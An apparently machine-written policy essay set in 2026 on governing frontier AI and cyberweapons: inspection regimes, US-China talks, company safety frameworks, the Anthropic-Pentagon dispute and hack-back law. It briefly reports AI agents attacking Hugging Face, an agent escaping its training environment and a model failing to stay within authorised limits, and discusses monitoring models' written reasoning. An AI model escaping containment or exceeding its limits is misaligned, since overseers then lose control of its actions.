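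CERN pools its members' money to build machines that none of them would pay for alone. A joint AI laboratory could give smaller countries a share in a frontier model, as the cost of keeping up at least doubles each year. But CERN's founding convention requires it to make its results generally available. That suits particle physics, but publishing the weights of a strong hacking model would arm attackers. If the laboratory kept the weights secret, its members would have to decide who could use them, which would reopen the dispute over control.

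A joint laboratory would not end the AI race by itself, since its members could keep building models at home. In 1946, the United States proposed a stricter arrangement for atomic energy, the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working.

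### What inspectors would check

OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that the most powerful AI would eventually need something like the IAEA. Under that agency's standard agreements, a government declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Each facility keeps accounts of its material in grams and kilograms. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to detect movements between visits. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. The agency sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If a government can't explain a gap, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

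For AI, governments would declare every data centre above an agreed size, the chips in it, and every training run above a compute threshold. Inspectors would count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the makers' sales records, and check how much electricity the site used.

Inspectors could then check whether the declared training was consistent with the site's computing capacity. A site with 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in total. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would take about 29 days. If the owner had declared only one such run in a year, the inspectors would want to know what the chips did in the other eleven months.

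The owner might say that the chips answered customers' questions. To test that, inspectors would need records of the computing itself. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that chips occasionally log a snapshot of the weights they are training, and that the developer later hand over a record of the whole run. Inspectors could check that the snapshots matched the record, which would make it difficult to pass one training run off as another. They could also test the finished model and examine how the company contained it. After July, containment would probably be the more urgent job.

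The comparison with uranium works best for AI's physical inputs. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are expensive and come from few suppliers, and the facilities for both are hard to hide. Even so, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites. An AI inspectorate would need similar powers from the start.

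Nuclear-style accounting works badly for trained models. It relies on the fact that a kilogram of uranium can't be in two places, so a theft leaves a gap. Copying a model's weights, like copying an exploit, leaves the original in place, so inspectors could find every chip accounted for and still miss the theft. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so the threshold for a dangerous model keeps moving, while the amount of uranium a simple bomb needs has not changed since 1945. An inspectorate could therefore help to control who builds the largest models, but it would help much less once a capable model's weights had spread.

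### What exists so far

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The panel is to publish a yearly summary of the evidence without telling governments what to do. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

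The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups. The Assembly designed it for discussion, so the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, could produce a chairs' summary but no binding rules. Diplomats are to draw on these summaries in 2027, when they review the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, which leaves out the military and intelligence services that build many of the most serious cyberweapons.

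A network of national AI safety institutes does more technical work. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. Its members have run joint exercises to see whether testers in different countries get the same results from the same model. Any future standard would need this work, because a limit on hacking ability means little if two laboratories measure that ability differently. China is not a member, so the network can't give the two leading AI powers assurance about each other's systems.

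### The dialogue between the United States and China

The first official talks between the United States and China on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), this was because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Carnegie argues that Washington should still refuse to trade chips for Chinese safety promises.

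The US and China tried again in September 2026, as part of their trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), citing the Chinese commerce ministry, calls this a first dialogue. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent chaired it, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. During Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to another round in November and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced.

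The United States and China did not fully agree on what to call their dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but used only "AI" in its own statement.

The incident channel could do the same job as the UN's directory of contacts if agents like those that attacked Hugging Face got into a Chinese power grid. But the American caller would need to show that the intrusion was an accident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government could do that. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asks what would count as an incident and who would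 staff each end of the line.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants to make the exchange more useful by having both sides share incident reports and methods for evaluating models, according to *China, US launch AI dialogue*. Sharing incident reports would be a very light form of inspection, because each government could compare the other's reports with what it had seen on its own networks.

Trump and Xi met again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that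 neither government has explained how the promise would work or how anyone would monitor it.

Bessent expected the November round of the dialogue, a separate meeting, to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed the date of 27 November, and three days before that date Caixin still described the meeting as upcoming. Neither government seems to have published an account of it by early December, so it is unclear whether it took place.

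### Military AI and autonomous weapons

In late 2024 the UN General Assembly called for states to examine military AI beyond weapons, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. UNIDIR has since asked whether the UN's cyber norms could serve as a model. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) draws lessons for military AI from the cyber talks, emphasizing cooperation, accountability and building confidence between states.

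Some parts of the cyber framework would transfer easily to AI. The directory of diplomats and technical experts could list people to call when a military AI system goes wrong. The norms that depend on what a government knew or intended would be harder to adapt.

Speed is another difficulty. In *Promoting Responsible State Behavior on the Use of AI*, Kerstin Vignard asks whether the UN's approach to cyber security would be enough for military AI, or whether it has been too slow and has left out technologists and companies. The dates support her doubt about speed, since the UN's first expert group on cyber security met in 2004 and states took another 21 years to agree on a permanent forum.

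Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, have moved no faster. They began in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

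Member states tried to settle the matter at a conference in November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused the word "negotiate" in the final report. After a night of talks, the members agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without saying whether it would be binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a "concrete result", while Human Rights Watch and other critics saw it as another delay, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

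Russia was the main obstacle, but not the only one. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing the Guardian, says that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. China and Iran were among the countries that expressed support for a new protocol or were open to one. American delegates mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control that week, but hesitated to accept a binding treaty on it.

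The majority could negotiate somewhere else. Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did so in 2008 and secured a treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way might discourage other countries from buying them, but it would not bind the states that build the most advanced ones.

### What richer and poorer countries want

Poorer countries often have different reasons for wanting a shared institution. Renata Dwan, who worked on the Global Digital Compact, said on the podcast *Global Dispatches* that Western governments and campaigners first treated AI mainly as a human rights issue, while many developing countries wanted to talk about access, skills and economic growth. Some of those countries suspected that "safety" was a way of keeping the technology from them. Dwan says agreement on the need to manage risks has grown since.

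The suspicion has a precedent in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. In return they were promised help with civilian nuclear power and disarmament talks by the five recognised nuclear powers. Many of the countries that gave up this right think the five have not kept their side of the bargain. An AI inspectorate that examined small countries while the United States and China kept the best models would invite the same complaint. The June directive strengthened that complaint because Washington cut off even its allies.

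An AI agency could offer members access to models and compute in return for following its rules. That would give poorer countries a reason to join, but each new user would add another way for a model to leak or an agent to escape. The agency would lower this risk if it ran the models itself and gave members the answers but not the weights.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, sees another inequality, between governments and companies. In early December, a few weeks before leaving office, he warned that AI had caused a historic transfer of power from the public to the private sector, which could "undermine the functioning of democratic societies". bdnews24 (2026) reports that he called for independent oversight and noted that even toys have rules. Afina (2023), in *How to deal with military AI's Oppenheimer moment*, made a similar point about defence companies, a handful of which were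 practically on a par with states because of the data they held.

Guterres is right that companies know more than governments about their own unreleased models. But the June directive showed that a determined government can still get a leading developer to switch off its best products with a single letter. The US government has that power over American developers, but most UN members do not, so the shift he describes is much greater for countries without a frontier company of their own.

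### Whether great powers would accept inspectors

The obvious objection is that the United States and China will never let foreigners inspect their best AI laboratories. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi called there for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), but such cooperation need not include admitting inspectors. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

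Supporters answer that great powers have accepted inspectors before, when each wanted to see what the other was doing. The Soviet Union dismissed inspection as spying for decades, but in 1987 it signed a treaty with the United States that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Each country posted inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. Neither side had to trust the other, and each accepted inspection of its own missiles in order to learn about its rival's.

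The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is an even closer precedent. The United States, Russia and China all belong to it, and its inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites. The rules let companies protect trade secrets unrelated to the inspection. AI inspectors could likewise count chips and check training records without taking a copy of the model weights.

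Biological weapons are a less encouraging precedent. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining it. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection scheme, arguing that it would expose business and defence secrets without reliably catching cheats. AI is hard to inspect for similar reasons, because the equipment that can make a dangerous product also does ordinary commercial work, and the product is easy to copy and hide.

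On balance, the precedents show that rivals can accept inspection if it can detect cheating and both sides fear going without it more than they fear being inspected. Shavit's method and others like it might meet the first condition, though nobody has tried them between hostile states. The second condition may be harder to meet. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that an inspector who counted China's chips would also help Washington decide which ones to cut off.

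## The case for companies setting their own limits

Companies can limit a dangerous technology without waiting for the United States and China to trust each other. Microsoft can send a patch to Windows machines in almost every country, and an AI developer can hold back a model the same day its engineers find something alarming. Treaties take years, and even Lutnick's first letter reached Anthropic three days after it released the models.

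People who want companies to set their own limits also argue that nobody else knows enough to do it well. Private firms run most of the networks that attackers break into, and they write the software and train the models. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign of 2025 in its own traffic and could close the spies' accounts without asking a court. Some supporters also say a company has a moral right to refuse to supply what its owners think wrong. Pfizer did this in 2016, when it restricted sales of its drugs to stop prisons using them in executions.

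A company can know its product well and still use poor judgement about it, as OpenAI did when it failed to act on the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack.

### Microsoft's rules for governments

Some companies have proposed rules for states. In February 2017, two months before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a treaty to protect civilians from government hacking in peacetime, as the Fourth Geneva Convention protects them in war. In *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention*, Smith (2017) conceded that no single step would be enough and said technology companies had to do more themselves.

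Microsoft followed the speech with three papers. According to Digital Watch's *Microsoft publishes new documents that continue to shape proposed convention*, they covered the treaty's main clauses, a set of principles for technology companies, and an independent organisation to identify attackers. Most of the clauses in Microsoft's *A Digital Geneva Convention to protect cyberspace* have a parallel in a past attack or an existing promise.

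| States would promise to | Related case or rule |
|---|---|
| Leave alone systems that people's safety depends on, such as hospitals and electricity companies | The UN's voluntary norm on critical infrastructure |
| Leave alone systems whose loss could damage the world economy, such as financial transactions and cloud services | NotPetya, which cost companies more than $10 billion |
| Not hack journalists, or private citizens involved in elections | Spyware used against journalists |
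| Not steal trade secrets to help companies compete | The 2015 agreement between the United States and China |
| Not put backdoors (hidden ways in) into mass-market products, or order companies to | The UN norm on secure supply chains |
| Adopt a clear policy on vulnerabilities that strongly favours reporting them to the maker | The NSA's silence about the flaw behind EternalBlue |
| Develop cyberweapons with restraint, and keep them limited, precise, not reusable and secure | Stuxnet's narrow payload and the theft of EternalBlue |
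| Not distribute cyberweapons, and act against those who do | The trade in commercial spyware |
| Limit attacks so that they avoid mass damage to civilian infrastructure | The power cuts in Ukraine |
| Help companies detect attacks and recover from them | The UN norm protecting computer emergency response teams |

The clauses on vulnerabilities and on weapons go further than anything diplomats have agreed to, because they would limit what a government may keep as well as what it may do. They are also the hardest to apply. Stuxnet had a narrow payload, but it spread through Windows exploits that worked on any unpatched machine. An agency can't build an exploit that nobody else could reuse, so its only option is to report the flaw and lose the weapon.

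Every duty in the table falls on governments rather than software makers, even though WannaCry needed a flaw in Windows to spread. Several clauses would directly protect Microsoft's products and its cloud business, but that is no reason to reject them, since Microsoft's customers would benefit too. Governments have nevertheless shown little interest, and none has adopted the text.

Companies had more success with promises about their own conduct. In April 2018, 34 of them, led by Microsoft, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. They agreed to protect customers everywhere, give users better tools to defend themselves, work together on security, and refuse to help governments launch cyberattacks on innocent citizens and businesses. *Microsoft Wants a Digital Geneva Convention*, a post on the Michigan Journal of International Law website, had already called this kind of commitment the part of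 Microsoft's plan most likely to succeed, because companies can adopt standards faster than states can. But Amazon, Apple and Google were not among the first signatories. The accord also has no penalties and leaves each company to decide who counts as innocent.

The law professor Ido Kilovaty (2020) argues in *Privatized Cybersecurity Law* that technology companies took on the role of international lawmakers because states could not agree, and that nobody elected these companies or can hold them to account. He accepts that Microsoft had good reasons to act, since state hacking harms its users and damages trust in its products. But he objects that words like "peace" and "humanitarian" make the rules sound neutral when a company with its own interests has chosen them.

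"Lawmaker" is too strong a word for Microsoft's role in 2017, because the treaty it proposed would bind nobody unless governments signed it. Kilovaty's criticism fits better when a company can enforce its decision alone. When a developer decides which requests its model will refuse or which customers may use it, millions of people have to live with a decision they can't vote on and usually can't appeal.

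### Thresholds and promises

AI developers have limited themselves mainly through safety frameworks. A company usually decides in advance which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to handle in the ordinary way, and what protections it would then need. It tests each new model for those capabilities. If a model has them before the protections are ready, the company is supposed to wait.

Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on reporting by Bloomberg, describes how Anthropic's early policy sorted models into numbered levels. A model at level 2 might give instructions for a biological weapon, but no more reliably or fully than an internet search. A model at level 3 could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use such a weapon. If a model reached level 3, Anthropic had to guard it better against theft and block dangerous answers. If the company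 could not do that at once, it had to deliberately weaken the model or postpone its release.

Anthropic's safety staff tested the policy in February 2025, when they warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might be able to help with biological weapons. Amodei delayed the launch, even though rivals were about to release models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and the company released it. That May, Anthropic applied the level 3 protections to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

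OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two main capability levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. Safeguards during development matter more after the break-in at Hugging Face, because it happened while OpenAI was still testing.

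These frameworks can work quickly and deal with technical detail. Their weakness is that the company sets the threshold, designs and grades the test, and can change the policy. Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections.

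Seven months later OpenAI shelved the October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This was close to what Anthropic had stopped promising to do. The decision protected the public from that model, but it was easier than pausing development, because OpenAI could keep selling the previous version. It also does not commit the company to do the same next time.

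Anthropic has shown restraint since it dropped the pledge. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models.

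Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a programmer's blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training it says it delayed, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. The blogger still believes that something moved, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and a company can be sued for false statements in a prospectus. But the prospectus described the delay as a business risk, while the November essay described it as leadership on safety. Anthropic had also released new versions of its products ten days before the listing.

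Anthropic gave outsiders a better view in October, when it agreed to let METR, the research organisation that also examined the Hugging Face attack, assess its models and safety practices. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, a finding that a company trying to reassure the public might not have wanted published. METR's report is stronger evidence than a company's own statement, although METR works inside Anthropic by agreement and has no legal right to stay.

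### Choosing who gets a dangerous model

When a developer thinks a model is too good at hacking for general release, it can give the model to selected defenders first, so they can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the scheme, named eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Partners were to use the model for defensive work and share what they learned. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for this work, and open-source maintainers could apply.

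The choice of partners was sensible, within limits. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, the fix protects everyone who installs the patch, including people who have never heard of Mythos. Anthropic also admitted Google, a direct competitor, which suggests the scheme was more than a way to reward friends.

But all eleven named partners were American, and JPMorganChase was the only bank among them. Most hospitals, town councils and foreign governments had to rely on patches from others, which do little for a badly configured network or an organisation's own software. A hospital that wanted to test its systems with the model had no published standard to meet and nobody to appeal to if Anthropic refused.

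OpenAI has relied more on checking applicants. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, which it started in February 2026, individuals can verify their identity and companies can apply on behalf of their security teams. Researchers who want more permissive models also need an invitation. Users may not steal data, spread malware or test systems without permission. The program gives wider access than Glasswing did, but verifying people's identities doesn't show what they intend to do.

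The company became stricter with GPT-6 Astra, which it named in September as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers received access to its full cyber abilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company plans to widen access and loosen these safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Until it does, ordinary security firms must defend their clients with a weaker tool than the testers have.

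Holding a model back costs the developer money. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had kept Mythos from general release between February and June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. A company will accept that loss more readily when it is ahead and well funded. It may also lose control over who gets access, as Anthropic did when Lutnick specified in his second letter which partners could use Mythos 5.

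### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Companies find it harder to choose their customers when the customer is a government that thinks it should not need their permission. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The military was already using Claude under a policy written for government customers.

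In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on access to Claude for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes Anthropic's account of what followed, given in a court petition. The company says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and that the talks collapsed over those two.

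The Pentagon holds that Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add prohibitions of its own. Emil Michael, the under secretary who also helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, made the practical case for this on CNBC on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as complaining that Anthropic's terms ruled out managing a battlefield or developing weapons, work that many of the department's contractors do. These limits are much broader than the two in Anthropic's petition, though Michael may have been describing the older terms. A ban on all weapons work would make Claude useless to much of the defence industry, but the two narrower limits would not.

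Amodei agrees that the military, not private companies, must make operational decisions. He argues that his two exceptions concern broad areas of use and would not let Anthropic interfere in a particular mission. He also says that today's models are not reliable enough to control weapons without a person. This second argument is stronger, because a manufacturer usually knows more than its customer about when a product will fail. His case on surveillance rests on values, and the Pentagon can fairly reply that voters did not choose Anthropic to decide what American law should allow.

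The government could have just stopped buying Claude, but in late February Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Hegseth sent two formal notices on 4 March, each under a different law. The government had usually applied this label to companies tied to foreign adversaries. It stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, and CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's claim that the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. American forces still used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had failed, which casts doubt on the claim that it was an urgent danger.

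Anthropic challenged each notice in a different court and got opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the first designation. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its own model.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so it would not do work the department considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The ruling covers Pentagon work and does not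 bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

The evidence behind that fear was mixed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after installation. The majority relied instead on the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also cited tasks the model had refused, although Anthropic later fixed those problems. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

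Henderson's reading seems to suit a supply-chain law better. A hidden backdoor is dangerous because the buyer does not know about it, whereas the Pentagon knew exactly what Anthropic would refuse and could have bought something else. The majority's reasoning would also apply to other developers, since every large AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. Anthropic made this point in its 13 October request for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

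The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided whether to rehear the case by early December, so the designation remains in force.

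The Pentagon started replacing Claude without waiting for the courts to rule. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026), and in September it expected to have moved all its classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Anthropic kept its own product out of uses it thought wrong, but whether it prevented those uses depends on what its competitors agree to.

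### Why companies ask for shared limits

Competition weakens self-restraint, and people inside the companies have said so. In July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow frontier AI if that became necessary, according to the business site Inc. Russia. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the initiative. Altman, who had criticised a call for a six-month pause in 2023, conceded that AI might have to slow down. He said the difficulty was finding a method that did not shut out smaller competitors or look like collusion between the biggest ones.

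Amodei took up the argument in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside AI companies, that leading developers in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that governments seek wider cooperation, including with China. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, he warned that within six to twelve months a more advanced swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reports that two days later Altman wrote that companies should do what they could themselves before turning to the state, and that they would need its help most for international coordination.

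David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, said that companies that want to slow down should do so without asking permission. He is partly right, since no law stopped Anthropic from delaying its training run or OpenAI from shelving a model. But slowing down alone is costly, and American antitrust law can make it illegal for competitors to agree to hold back their products. Altman thinks companies need not wait for an exemption, though their lawyers might be more cautious.

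On 30 November, Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Work on safety is exempt. He wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one he recommends.

His estimate that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart helps explain the gap. A developer that waits loses less time than the full length of the wait, since its researchers can go on using the previous model, but waiting 90 days after every new model could still use up much of a small lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The same article reports the objection of Brivael Le Pogam, who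 co-founded an AI video company, that established developers would end up writing the rules and closing the market to newcomers.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal on the same day. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to raise each limit only after showing that the safeguards are good enough. They argue that without shared rules, careful companies will fall behind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They said OpenAI's pause in September, after an agent escaped its training environment, had come "at a real competitive cost".

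They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. The measure takes little compute and is hard to dispute if every company tests its model on the same unseen text. But a model's skill at hacking also depends on later training and the tools it can use, which may not improve its perplexity, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well they break into a network.

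OpenAI would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing, which Brockman has warned is getting harder. Researchers now monitor models by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports Brockman's concern that future models will do more of their computation without writing it down.

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. An agreement among American companies would also not last long by itself. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers, so after about a year of slowing down they would either need Beijing's cooperation or lose their lead.

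## The case for private firms acting under government authority

A company that holds back its own AI model does nothing to stop a ransomware gang in another country. The gang's victims are often companies, and a few of them employ better hackers than their national police do. Some officials and security firms therefore want governments to authorise private companies to act against attackers, while the government decides whom they may act against and how.

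A state claims the sole right to use force against foreign attackers and owes its people protection in return. It can usually provide this protection against an army, which has to get past its soldiers first. But a foreign hacker can reach a company's network without meeting any government defence. The state can't protect the company, yet still forbids it to hit back. Lucas Kello, a political scientist at Oxford, calls this problem the "sovereignty gap". In his chapter *Private Sector Cyberweapons* (2018), he asks whether arming companies would close the gap. He finds real benefits, but judges that the risks to the companies, to innocent parties and to international stability are greater. Supporters of government authorisation accept his account of the problem and think official control can reduce the risks.

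The American government's case starts with the scale of the crime. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) says consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Losses that large mean present defences often fail, but they are not evidence that hacking the criminals would help. The record of police operations is mildly encouraging. In February 2024 police from ten countries seized servers belonging to LockBit, then the most active ransomware gang. The gang was back online within a week, but Britain's National Crime Agency later counted 69 active hackers working with it, down from 194.

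### Active defence and the law

Active defence ranges from watching an intruder on one's own network to breaking into the intruder's machine, which companies usually call "hacking back".

| Measure | What the defender does | US law, without government authority |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | Puts a fake server or file on its own network and watches who touches it | Legal |
| Beacon | Hides code in a file so that a stolen copy reports where someone opens it | Unclear, because the code runs on another person's machine |
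| Takedown | Asks a court for control of web addresses or servers that criminals use | Legal with a court order |
| Entry | Breaks into the attacker's machine to identify the attacker or find stolen data | A crime |
| Disruption | Disables the attacker's machine or wipes its data | A crime |

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a federal crime to enter a computer without authorisation, with no exception for victims. Companies have done a good deal within that limit. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* cites Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, which dismantles criminals' infrastructure by legal means.

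Tom Graves, a Republican congressman from Georgia, tried to loosen the limit with the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which he introduced in 2017 and again in 2019. It would have let a victim enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, interrupt the attack or watch what the attacker did next. The victim would have had to notify the FBI first and wait for an acknowledgement, but would not have needed its approval. Neither version got out of committee. Critics feared that victims would target the wrong computer or disrupt police investigations, and an American law could not protect them from prosecution abroad. Volz reports in *Trump gives green light to US companies to aim hacks at cybercriminals* that no earlier administration had publicly endorsed the idea, partly because officials worried about provoking more conflict and exposing companies to lawsuits.

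In 2025 another Republican, David Schweikert, proposed reviving letters of marque, the commissions that once let private ships capture enemy vessels, for use against online scammers. Congress has not passed that bill either. When Trump approved his own scheme a year later, CNN called the companies "cyber privateers" (Hardy, 2026, *Missed the Marque*). The comparison is only partly right, because privateers chose which ships to attack and made their money from what they captured. Under the new scheme, officials must approve every operation, and the rules do not yet specify how anyone will be paid.

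### The memorandum of August 2026

On 12 August, Trump signed the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). It creates a programme under the National Coordination Center, a federal body that works against international crime. Two directors run the programme, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security.

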